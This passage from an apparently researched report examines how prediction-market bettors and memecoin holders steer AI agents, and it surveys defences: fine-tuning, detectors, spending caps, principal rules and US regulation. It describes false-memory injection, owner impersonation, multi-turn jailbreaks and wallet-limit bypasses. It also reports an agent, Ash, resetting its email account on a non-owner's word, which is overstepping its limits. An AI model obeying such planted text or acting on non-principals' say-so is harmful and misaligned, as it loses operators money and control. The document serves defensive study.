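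These markets were also small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the bet. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders or more activity, and on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site. A second experiment, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results. In an older study of horse races, by contrast, the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, although the experimenter cancelled those bets before the race.

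Suppose an agent publishes a warning about a company whenever a market puts the chance of its bankruptcy above 60%. The price is 57%, and somebody who has bet against the company's shares pushes it to 62%. If each kind of push accounted for half of the gap in the experiment, the average effect after a week is still about 3.8 points, which leaves the price just above 60%. The trader can trigger the warning by spending as little as $2. A filter for prompt injection wouldn't help, because the agent has read a genuine price and followed its operator's rule.

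Averaging the price helped Polymarket's Bitcoin contract but wouldn't help much on Manifold, where an average over the following week would still be about four points too high. A better rule would ignore thinly traded markets or require a second source to agree, since heavily traded markets and markets with a second source were harder to manipulate in the experiment.

### Training and detection

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, so that it gives an operator's instructions more weight than a stranger's and gives no weight to commands in a web page. Anthropic reports that the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was largest in coding, computer use and browser use. All three involve reading text that strangers may have written, so the result is consistent with better training of this kind, but the tests compare whole models and don't isolate its effect.

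A model that has learned whose instructions take priority must still identify who is giving them. Ash refused the impostor when it could see his account number but obeyed him when it relied on his name. ElizaOS didn't check who had written an entry in its memory, so a stranger's text could pass for an earlier conversation. Developers' written rules on whose instructions count can't help if the software gives the model the wrong source for an instruction.

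Patlan and colleagues tried fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, to resist false memories. They trained it further on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests, and included short explanations of how to reach the right action. They then tested it on the 31 one-step tasks with 121 attacks.

| Version of the model | Completed the task with no attack | Completed the task under attack | Attacker succeeded |
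|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9% | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| With defensive instructions | 83.9% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 87.1% | 85.1% | 1.7% |

Attacks succeeded 103 times against the original model, 67 times against the model with defensive instructions and twice after fine-tuning. The defensive instructions also made the agent less useful under attack, while the fine-tuned model nearly always did what the user wanted. The explanations seem to have mattered, because about 8.3% of attacks succeeded without them. Training only on attacks lowered performance on normal tasks to about 80%.

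This is the most encouraging result in CrAIBench, but the test covered only one small model, single-step tasks and a fixed set of attacks. The test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker could study the fine-tuned model and write new false memories for it, or if the memory contained something subtler than an instruction, such as months of friendly mentions of a token.

Operators can also use a second program to detect hostile text before the agent reads it. Patlan and colleagues tested three detectors with GPT-4o. The best, Meta's PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the malicious memories. DataSentinel was barely better than no detector and raised false alarms on 40% of ordinary tasks. The researchers think the detectors fail because they look for commands, while a false memory looks like a record of a command the agent has already carried out.

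### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Marking text as data is the simplest way to keep what an agent reads from controlling what it does. This stopped the first request for money in the ElizaOS test, but the same model still read the marked text and chose the action, so a better attack could get past it. Every agent in CrAIBench had this protection, but memory injection still succeeded.

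A stronger design uses one program to read strangers' posts and another to decide what to do. The first can only fill in a short form that records details such as whether a post asks a question and what it is about. The second receives only the completed form. A stranger could still lie about the topic, but couldn't write a command that the second program would read. CrAIBench doesn't test this design.

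Separation would suit an agent that sorts customer complaints better than one like Truth Terminal. An agent whose job is to have interesting conversations with strangers has to let their words affect its own. Separation also can't help when the agent legitimately needs the manipulated information, such as the market price in the bankruptcy example.

### Limits on memory, spending and transfers

An operator could let only trusted people write to an agent's long-term memory, or give each user a separate memory. Separate memories would probably have stopped the ElizaOS attack, because a message from one person on Discord would never have appeared in another person's conversation on X. But shared memory is part of what makes ElizaOS useful to online groups. Patlan and colleagues recommend checking where stored text came from, though they don't test any such checks.

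Ash's constitution shows a gap in such limits. If the owner had had to approve every new entry in memory, he would have seen a link to a harmless document and might reasonably have said yes. The non-owner could then have changed the document the next day. To prevent this, the agent would need to save a copy of the approved text or ask again after each change.

Spending caps limit the loss when other defences fail. Lobstar Wilde usually gave away a few hundred dollars at a time, so a cap of $500 a day would have allowed its normal gifts and stopped the transfer of its entire balance. Someone who found a reliable way to manipulate it could still have taken $15,000 in a month if nobody was watching. The attacker must also be unable to raise the cap. In the Grok theft, the attacker first sent the wallet a token that unlocked larger transfers.

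A list of approved recipients is stricter, but Patlan and colleagues point out that it gets in the way of users who often pay new people, and that an attacker might persuade someone to add an address. They regard approval through a separate channel, such as a message to the user's phone, as a last resort because it removes much of the benefit of an autonomous agent. They measured neither defence, and CrAIBench has no test of spending caps.

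The researchers did test an instruction telling the agent to ask for approval, but this is much weaker than a wallet that won't sign without the owner's phone. A false memory can make the agent think it already has permission, but the wallet's check doesn't depend on what the agent thinks. *Agents of Chaos* has another example of the difference. A non-owner wanted an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash proposed resetting its whole email account and twice asked the non-owner, rather than its owner, for confirmation. The non-owner agreed both times. The reset cut off Ash's access to its email and didn't delete the message.

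These limits protect an agent's money better than they protect what it posts. A token holder usually wants a post, and spending caps don't stop posts because posting is free. A filter that blocks token names or a person who approves posts can help, but there are far more posts to check than transfers. Ayrey's experience with Truth Terminal suggests that reviewers struggle when every draft is already about somebody's token.

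### Attackers who adapt

A defence that blocks a fixed list of attacks may fail once the attacker changes approach. In the ElizaOS tests, for example, the marked text stopped the researchers' first request, but they later got past it. In *Agents of Chaos*, several people failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded by opening a new channel. A benchmark that ended after the first few failed attempts would have recorded the agent as secure.

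Persistence within a conversation can also help an attacker. The testing company Promptfoo found that attempts to make GPT-5.2 break its own rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline but 78.5% in conversations with several turns, according to VentureBeat. The model is no longer current, and breaking a model's safety rules is different from making it promote a token. But an agent on social media has many conversations of this kind, and people can keep trying.

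Some developers now test against attackers that adapt. Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each browser environment. The company has also run a live bug bounty, a scheme that normally pays outsiders for attacks that work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised a large public competition in which entrants hid instructions where agents would read them. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes.

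Bounties and competitions are closer to a speculative market than scripted tests are, because people may gain something by succeeding. But a bounty hunter is paid for reporting a weakness, which the developer can then fix, whereas a token holder makes money by keeping it secret and using it again.

Neither CrAIBench nor *Agents of Chaos* varies what attackers stand to gain or puts an agent in front of a crowd of its token holders. Ash faced pressure from several people at once, but they had no money at stake and knew they were testing it. Truth Terminal is still better evidence about crowds with money at stake than either experiment, even though nobody can test what would have happened in October 2024 without the holders.

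An experiment could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Researchers could run several copies of one agent on a private social network and give each copy an audience of 100 people. If the agent mentioned a made-up token, each person would earn nothing, $1 or $50, depending on their audience. The researchers could count people's messages and the agent's mentions of the token, and track how the arguments changed over several weeks. A larger reward would probably lead people to send more messages and share whatever worked, even if it didn't make any single message more persuasive.

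## Commitments and market rules that protect an agent's principals

Spending caps and input separation limit what an outsider's text can do once an agent has read it. Rules take effect earlier, because they fix in advance how an agent, its builders or an exchange will respond to someone who holds a position. A rule for the agent blocks attempts to steer it directly. Rules for builders and companies mostly block attempts to pay or pressure the agent's principals. Exchange rules can stop some people from taking a position at all, and they are the main protection against a corrupted settlement.

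### Instructions from people who are not principals

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It names Anthropic, operators and users as principals. Other people, other AI agents, web pages and emails are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions from them as information, not as orders. If a user asks Claude to summarise an email containing the instruction "buy this token now", Claude can mention the instruction but shouldn't buy anything.

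The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI gives every instruction an authority level, and its models prioritise higher levels, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a passage from the first version saying that instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs should be treated as information. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 but left the ranking fundamentally unchanged, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

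The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. It also bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not promote a token may not ask another agent to do it either. New guidance covers how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This guidance is relevant to memory injection, but it can't do much if the software doesn't record who wrote each memory.

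An August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A stranger who writes to an agent that "your holders want to hear from you" relies on such a premise, because the agent may have no token and owe the holders nothing.

A bettor who is also a user is harder to deal with. Someone who talks to an agent on X has a user's authority if the operator's software passes public posts to the model as user messages, but none if it passes them as retrieved text. Even a user has authority mainly over the help they receive. The agent can look up a token's price for a user who asks privately, but if that user asks for a post praising the token to the agent's followers, the operator should decide, because the agent would be speaking in the operator's name.

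Anthropic relies mostly on Claude's judgment here. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out most rules itself. It keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme harms, such as helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and promoting a token isn't one of them. An agent that uses judgment handles unusual requests better, but a persistent stranger can keep arguing with it, and Anthropic acknowledges that firm rules are harder to manipulate. An operator can add a firm rule by restricting what its agent may post.

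Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's document as more rule-based than Anthropic's, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and experiments are needed to find out how often models follow them.

### Policies for an agent that people bet on

An operator could turn these principles into four policies. Each extends something a developer or builder already does, but the versions for token holders and bettors are proposals.

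| Policy | Existing practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Don't endorse tokens | OpenClaw bans crypto talk on its Discord server | Give everyone who asks the same fixed reply |
| Don't accept gifts | Steinberger and Levine refused creator fees | Lock the agent's wallet so that it can't use tokens from strangers |
| Don't pursue a price | OpenAI limits the goals its models may adopt | Keep bets on the agent out of what it reads when it makes decisions |
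| Report pressure | Both developers tell models to raise certain concerns | Log every request that names a token or contract tied to the agent |

The ban on endorsements should cover criticism too, because anyone who has bet against a token would profit if the agent disowned it. But an agent can't stay silent when a customer asks whether a token is official, because the customer might lose money. The operator could write one reply for all such questions: "We have not issued a token and do not discuss tokens." The first use may move the price, but traders learn nothing new when it is repeated.

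In the steering inequality, a fixed reply brings *b* close to *a*, so even a trader with a large position gains little from steering. But the fixed-reply policy has to be very reliable. If a message costs one cent and has a one in a million chance of breaking the policy, anyone with more than 10,000 one-dollar contracts can still expect to gain by sending it. The operator should therefore enforce the policy with a filter outside the model as well as an instruction.

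The agent normally can't refuse a token sent to its blockchain wallet, but it can leave gifts alone, without selling them, sending them to anyone or counting them as its own money. Destroying them would permanently reduce the supply and give the sender something to advertise. The operator should follow the same policy, because a reviewer who holds gifted tokens isn't a neutral judge of the agent's drafts.

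An agent can use a market price as evidence about the world, but problems arise when its operator rewards it for raising a price. Spore.fun does this by letting an agent "die" when its token falls too far. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, prohibited the model from adopting goals of its own, such as accumulating resources. That rule doesn't stop operators from giving the model a financial target, so operators have to avoid doing so themselves.

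An agent should take extra care with the prices of bets on its own conduct. A price of 80 cents on "Will this agent publish the file?" shows that traders expect the agent to publish, not that it should. If the agent treats the price as advice, it could make the forecast come true.

Reports help because an operator who sees only the agent's posts never learns about the requests it refused. A useful report gives the time, the account, the exact request, any offer or threat, and the agent's response. The agent shouldn't try to work out who holds the token, since it usually can't. It should report the request whether the sender is a speculator or a curious fan.

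Anthropic already tells Claude to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority, and often to treat them as grounds for reporting a concern. OpenAI's October version tells the model to flag evidence of compromised oversight, according to Mowshowitz. If an agent gets thousands of messages, a daily digest would be enough for ordinary requests, but threats, impersonation and offers of money to staff should trigger immediate alerts. The digest should mark the messages as untrusted text, because another AI system may read it.

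### What builders and companies can do

A builder who refuses creator fees closes off the easiest form of payment. The refusal works best as a public commitment made before a token exists, while there is no money to give up. A project's front page could say that it has no token, that its developers will not claim fees from one, and that any token with its name is unauthorised. This is a proposal, though Steinberger's refusal came close to it. Giving the fees to charity would be weaker protection, because the builder would still have a reason to want more trading, and promoters could advertise the donation.

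Refusal doesn't stop the messages, as Steinberger found. Public disavowal may reduce them eventually, but it can also crash the token and anger people who have just lost money. RedwoodJS's disavowal and even Yegge's milder withdrawal had this effect. Anyone who knows a disavowal is coming can sell first, so a company should tell as few people as possible beforehand and publish the statement everywhere at once.

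Disavowing a token early limits the harm. By the time a token graduates on Pump.fun, traders have put in about 85 SOL, after withdrawals. At $80 per SOL, that is $6,800, the most that all its buyers together can lose at that point, apart from fees, even though the formula gives the token a market value of about $33,000. After graduation, there is no such limit on what later buyers can put in. But most tokens fail unnoticed, and a company that denounced each one by name would be advertising them. A standing notice that names no token avoids this, and a specific denial makes sense once customers start asking or someone forges an endorsement.

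Disclosing holdings is the usual remedy for a builder who has already accepted tokens. Ayrey disclosed his GOAT holdings, and Yegge was open about his fees. Readers can then discount what the builder says, but the builder still has the same incentive, and traders learn whom to press. A promise not to sell before a fixed date would prevent a sudden sale like Huntley's, but it would also keep the builder exposed to the price for longer, so it is simpler never to take the tokens.

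Companies also need rules for their own staff. A ban on trading on confidential information, like OpenAI's, still lets an engineer bet on a release date without using any secrets and then argue for the date that would win the bet. A ban on holding any position tied to the company's products would prevent this. It would also apply to an employee who made a harmless $5 bet years ago, so the company could let people report old positions and sell them without punishment. A company that wants its staff's forecasts could instead run an internal market with principal-aligned payments.

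Keeping timing secret protects against leaks but makes each secret more valuable. Suppose a company has decided to release a model on Friday and outsiders put the chance at 50%. An employee who buys 10,000 Yes contracts at 50 cents makes a $5,000 profit. If the company announces the date first, Yes might rise to 95 cents, and the same purchase would make only $500. But the announcement also makes delaying the launch more profitable. No contracts would then cost five cents, so someone who can delay the launch could spend $500 on 10,000 of them and collect $10,000. Before the announcement, $500 would have bought 1,000 No contracts and paid $1,000.

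Announcing a release early discourages insider trading but raises the reward for sabotage. A company could reduce both risks by limiting the release decision to a few people who are barred from betting, and announcing the release only when it happens. But customers would get less notice, and other staff would have less chance to point out a fault.

### The rule against insuring a stranger's life

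A similar problem arose in eighteenth-century London, where people bought insurance on the lives of strangers, including public figures. The Life Assurance Act 1774 barred people from insuring a life in which they had no interest, and limited any payout to the value of the interest they had. A creditor, for example, could insure a debtor's life for the amount of the debt.

The insurable interest rule requires someone who takes out a life insurance policy to have a stake in the insured person's survival. It was meant to stop gambling disguised as insurance, and it also removes a motive for murder. In *Grigsby v. Russell*, a 1911 US Supreme Court case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a policy without such an interest gives its owner a "sinister counter interest" in the insured person's death.

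For event contracts, the principle requires that a holder's payout from an event be no larger than their loss from it. Suppose someone would lose *L* dollars if an event happened and holds *Q* contracts that each pay $1 if it does. Once they have paid for the contracts, their net gain from the event is *Q* − *L*. If the law caps *Q* at *L*, they never gain by causing the event. A shop that would lose $10,000 if its AI agent went offline could buy up to 10,000 contracts on an outage, but a stranger who would lose nothing couldn't buy any. Principal-aligned mechanisms satisfy a similar condition by adjusting what they pay forecasters.

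An insurable-interest requirement would block all three routes, because an outsider would have no position to profit from. It would also end nearly all speculation on agents. Insurance works without speculators because the insurer takes the other side of each policy and normally wants the insured person to live. An event contract needs someone else to take the other side. Enforcement would also be difficult, because the holder of a contract can sell it within seconds. In *Grigsby*, the court let a man sell his life insurance policy to a doctor who had no insurable interest, because the man had taken out the policy honestly.

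English courts sometimes refused to enforce wagers that harmed the person they were about. In 1778 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, threw out a claim over a bet on whether the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat living in London, was a man or a woman. One of his reasons was the harm to d'Eon, who had not agreed to the betting and had feared abduction by gamblers who wanted to settle the question. A builder who finds strangers trading in a market about him is in much the same position.

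### What US exchanges may list

US law lets strangers bet on events but makes exchanges responsible for choosing which ones are suitable. Cleary Gottlieb explains that an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" and must have rules against abusive practices. It must also monitor trading in real time, according to Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*. These duties are relevant to both steering and corrupted settlement. Bans on particular traders can also keep an agent's principals out of the market.

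A contract on whether one AI agent will name a token by Friday looks readily susceptible to manipulation, because anyone can write to the agent for free. An exchange could make the contract safer with a long averaging period, low position limits and a settlement source that traders can't edit, or it could decline to list it. The rule initially leaves that judgment to the exchange. Established exchanges have complained that prediction markets exploit a process that lets them create contracts without explicit approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

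In March 2026 the CFTC asked exchanges to talk to it before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation or insider trading. For sports contracts, exchanges should also work with the leagues, according to ArcaMax. AI agents have no close equivalent of a league, but an exchange could contact an agent's operator before listing a contract. The operator could identify staff who shouldn't trade and say which records would show what the agent did.

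Exchanges can also ban traders who can influence an event. According to Dechert, a CFTC advisory in February discussed two cases that Kalshi's own enforcement team had resolved. In one, a political candidate had bet on his own candidacy, and in the other, a video editor for a YouTube channel had bet on contracts about the channel. In June, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify their employment, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*.

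Employment checks could catch an engineer at an AI company, but not a stranger who messages its agent. A ban on trading by anyone "able to influence the event" would cover everyone with an account on X if it included all those who can write to a public agent, but would miss the people in the GOAT case if it included only staff. A more workable rule would ban steering the agent and bar anyone who holds a contract on an agent from contacting it about the event. Exchanges would need the operator's logs to enforce this rule.

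The law treats insiders and outsiders differently. On 31 March 2026 the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, called it a myth that insider trading law doesn't apply to prediction markets, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Warns Against Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* (2026). His position is compatible with the long tradition of letting farmers trade on what they know about their own crops. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that event contracts have no shareholders to whom an insider owes a duty. However, an employee who trades on an employer's secrets may still break a duty to the employer.

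A stranger who steers an agent usually hasn't broken such a duty, so a prosecutor would have to show fraud or manipulation. That seems easier if the stranger planted a false memory or impersonated the operator than if he openly asked the agent to post something, even if he stood to make the same profit.

### Regulators' actions and bills in 2026

The CFTC changed its approach several times during the year. The table draws mainly on Gayed (2026), *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. Its information on the October proposal comes from Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

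| Date | CFTC action | Likely effect on bets about agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Withdraws a 2024 proposal to ban whole categories of contract | Little direct effect |
| 12 March | Publishes guidance on manipulation | Exchanges should consult it about vulnerable contracts |
| October | Proposes to codify its exclusive jurisdiction | States would have less power to ban such contracts |
| 23 November | Adopts permanent reporting rules | Investigators can identify traders more easily |
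| 3 December | Proposes limits on advertising and promotion | Would restrict undisclosed promotion by influencers |
| 4 December | Adopts a public-interest test for certain contracts | Most contracts on an agent's posts fall outside it |

Under the December test, the CFTC asks first whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal conduct, and then whether it is against the public interest. The final rule counts a contract as involving one of these activities only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. A contract on whether someone will steal from an agent's wallet by Friday would presumably count as involving illegal conduct, but one on whether the agent will name token X by Friday would not, so the main protection is still the older requirement about manipulation.

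The 3 December proposal would also restrict "risk-free" trading bonuses and the use of credit cards. Its limits on influencers cover the promotion of prediction markets, so they might apply to an AI agent that takes money to secretly advertise a contract, but probably not to one that posts the word a bettor needs to win a bet.

Members of Congress have focused on insiders. In June Bryan Steil, a Republican, introduced a bill to stop members from betting on public policy, according to PYMNTS's *Bill Introduced to Bar Insider Trading on Prediction Markets by Lawmakers* (2026). In November the Democrats Sean Casten and Ted Lieu introduced one with incentives for whistleblowers who report suspected insider trading, according to Bulusu's *US lawmakers introduce bill to crack down on insider trading* (2026). Whistleblowers could help at AI companies, where a colleague may notice an engineer's bet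 before an exchange does, but neither bill is aimed at strangers who message an agent.

### Why memecoins escape most of these rules

Exchange rules depend on someone choosing to list a contract and writing its terms. A memecoin can trade without either step, and it has no settlement to supervise. If one launchpad refuses the token, the person launching it can try another.

A memecoin also falls outside the rules for derivatives, which take their value from another asset or variable, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. GOAT's terms don't tie its value to what Truth Terminal does, though traders may treat the token as a bet on the bot. The CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation in the trading of commodities themselves, which may include memecoins, but it doesn't approve each commodity before trading starts.

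In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, said that typical memecoins aren't securities and warned that securities law doesn't protect people who buy them. Under a test that the US Supreme Court set in 1946, an investment contract is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The staff compared memecoins to collectibles, reasoning that buyers expect to profit from attention and trading, and that nobody pools their money to run a business.

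That statement isn't binding, and it doesn't cover a product that someone calls a memecoin to avoid the law. Fraud is illegal either way. A builder who tells buyers he will use their money to make a token more valuable may come closer to selling a security. GAS and RALPH holders hoped to profit from what Yegge and Huntley did, although neither man had created the token. The legal risk gives builders another reason to stay away from tokens but does little to deter an anonymous launcher.

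Launchpads are probably the best place for a rule on memecoins. The launchpad Bags could refuse to assign fees to a person until that person agrees, and label every token whose namesake has not approved it. Builders would no longer find a large balance waiting for them, and buyers would know that the namesake had not yet endorsed the token. Promoters could still launch tokens and pester people, or move to a launchpad without these rules. The rules would therefore do more to block payments to principals than to prevent steering.

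### The case against restriction

Jacobs, McKay and Salley write that supporters of prediction markets call them a public good because they give people accurate information quickly, while critics see them as casinos that reward leaks. Both can be right about different contracts. A forecast of a model's release date helps customers plan, but a forecast of whether an agent will name a token by Friday is of little use to anyone who hasn't bet on it, so banning that contract would lose almost no useful information.

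Public Citizen, an American consumer group, wants a broader ban. It argues that contracts on elections and geopolitical events are especially open to insider trading and manipulation by the candidates and officials who control the outcomes. The same argument would rule out contracts on AI release dates, which developers control. That seems too broad if a company can keep its staff out of the market and the forecast is useful to others. The argument is more convincing for contracts that one message could decide.

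Exchanges have some reason to police themselves. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* warns that ordinary traders may leave if they think they keep betting against insiders. Suppose someone buys Yes contracts at a fair price of 50 cents, and one seller in ten already knows that the answer is No. The buyer loses 50 cents on each contract from such a seller and breaks even on average with the rest. The average loss is five cents a contract, or 10% of the money staked, which should be enough to drive away traders who notice it. But an exchange also earns fees from a popular contract that somebody is manipulating, and some of the harm falls on the agent's operator rather than the exchange.

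The strongest practical objection to bans is that they may push betting to places with fewer rules. Suppose steering an agent would earn a bettor $3,000 on average. On an exchange that verifies its customers' identities, a 5% chance of a $100,000 penalty has an expected cost of $5,000, which is more than the bettor would gain. On an anonymous overseas site, the chance of the same penalty might be one in 1,000, which lowers the expected cost to $100. A ban that moved the bettor overseas could therefore cause an attempt that the regulated exchange would have deterred.

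Speaking to Congress, CFTC chairman Selig (2026) warned anyone who commits fraud or manipulation in the agency's markets that "we will find you". This threat is more credible on an exchange that collects traders' names than on Polymarket's overseas site, which ArcaMax describes as unregulated.

How much betting would move is uncertain. Some bettors would go overseas, but others wouldn't bother, and a smaller market limits how large a position is worth taking. Memecoins already let anyone speculate on an agent, so some of this displacement has happened without a ban. A narrow restriction looks sensible. Exchanges could avoid contracts that a single easy act can decide, and keep those that many people act on and whose forecasts have an obvious use.

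### The first day of an unwanted token

Suppose a bicycle shop runs an AI agent called Pedal, which answers questions on X. At nine one morning, a stranger tells Pedal that a token called PEDAL has reached a $20,000 market value and asks Pedal to thank the community. Whoever launched the token has assigned its creator fees to the shop's X account and sent 5% of the supply to a small wallet that Pedal uses for refunds.

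If Pedal replies at all, it should use the shop's fixed sentence and leave out the token's ticker and address. It shouldn't follow links or claim fees. It also shouldn't store a note that it "has a token", because it might later treat that note as fact. It should send the shop the stranger's message and a record of the tokens in its wallet, then go back to answering questions about bicycles. If it has already thanked the community, it should report that too, and not try to repair the mistake with more posts.

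The shop should first find out what happened. Within an hour, someone should save the messages and the token's address, check whether Pedal has posted about the token, and ask staff whether they launched it or bought any. Anyone who did should take no part in decisions about Pedal that day. The shop should also block posts that contain the ticker or address and limit the wallet to paying refunds.

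Pedal should leave the gift alone. With SOL at $80, the gift would appear to be worth $1,000 under Pump.fun's formula, but selling it would bring in about $880 before fees and push the price down by 23%. The money would come from other buyers of the token, perhaps including customers, and traders would see Pedal's wallet selling.

By midday, the shop should decide whether to respond publicly. If only the stranger has mentioned the token, the standing notice on its website is enough. If customers are asking, the shop should post one short denial from its official account, saying it didn't create the token and will not claim the fees. At this market value, buyers have only about $4,800 in the pool, but their losses could grow much larger if the shop waits a week. The shop shouldn't predict the price, argue with holders or promise another announcement, which would give traders something new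 to bet on.

The developer of Pedal's underlying model has a smaller role. It doesn't own the shop's name and shouldn't comment on the token, but it can see patterns that one shop can't. If the shop reports the messages, the developer can check, as far as its privacy rules allow, whether people have sent similar ones to other agents, and add the successful ones to its tests. If the senders falsely claimed to speak for the developer, it should tell the shop how to recognise a genuine instruction. It should also remind its staff not to trade the token.

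If the stranger held an event contract instead, the shop should contact the exchange that day, provide Pedal's official posting record and ask how the contract will settle. It should also keep to its existing plans. If Pedal was already going to post about a race on Friday, cancelling the post to spoil a bet would pay the people who had bet against the post.
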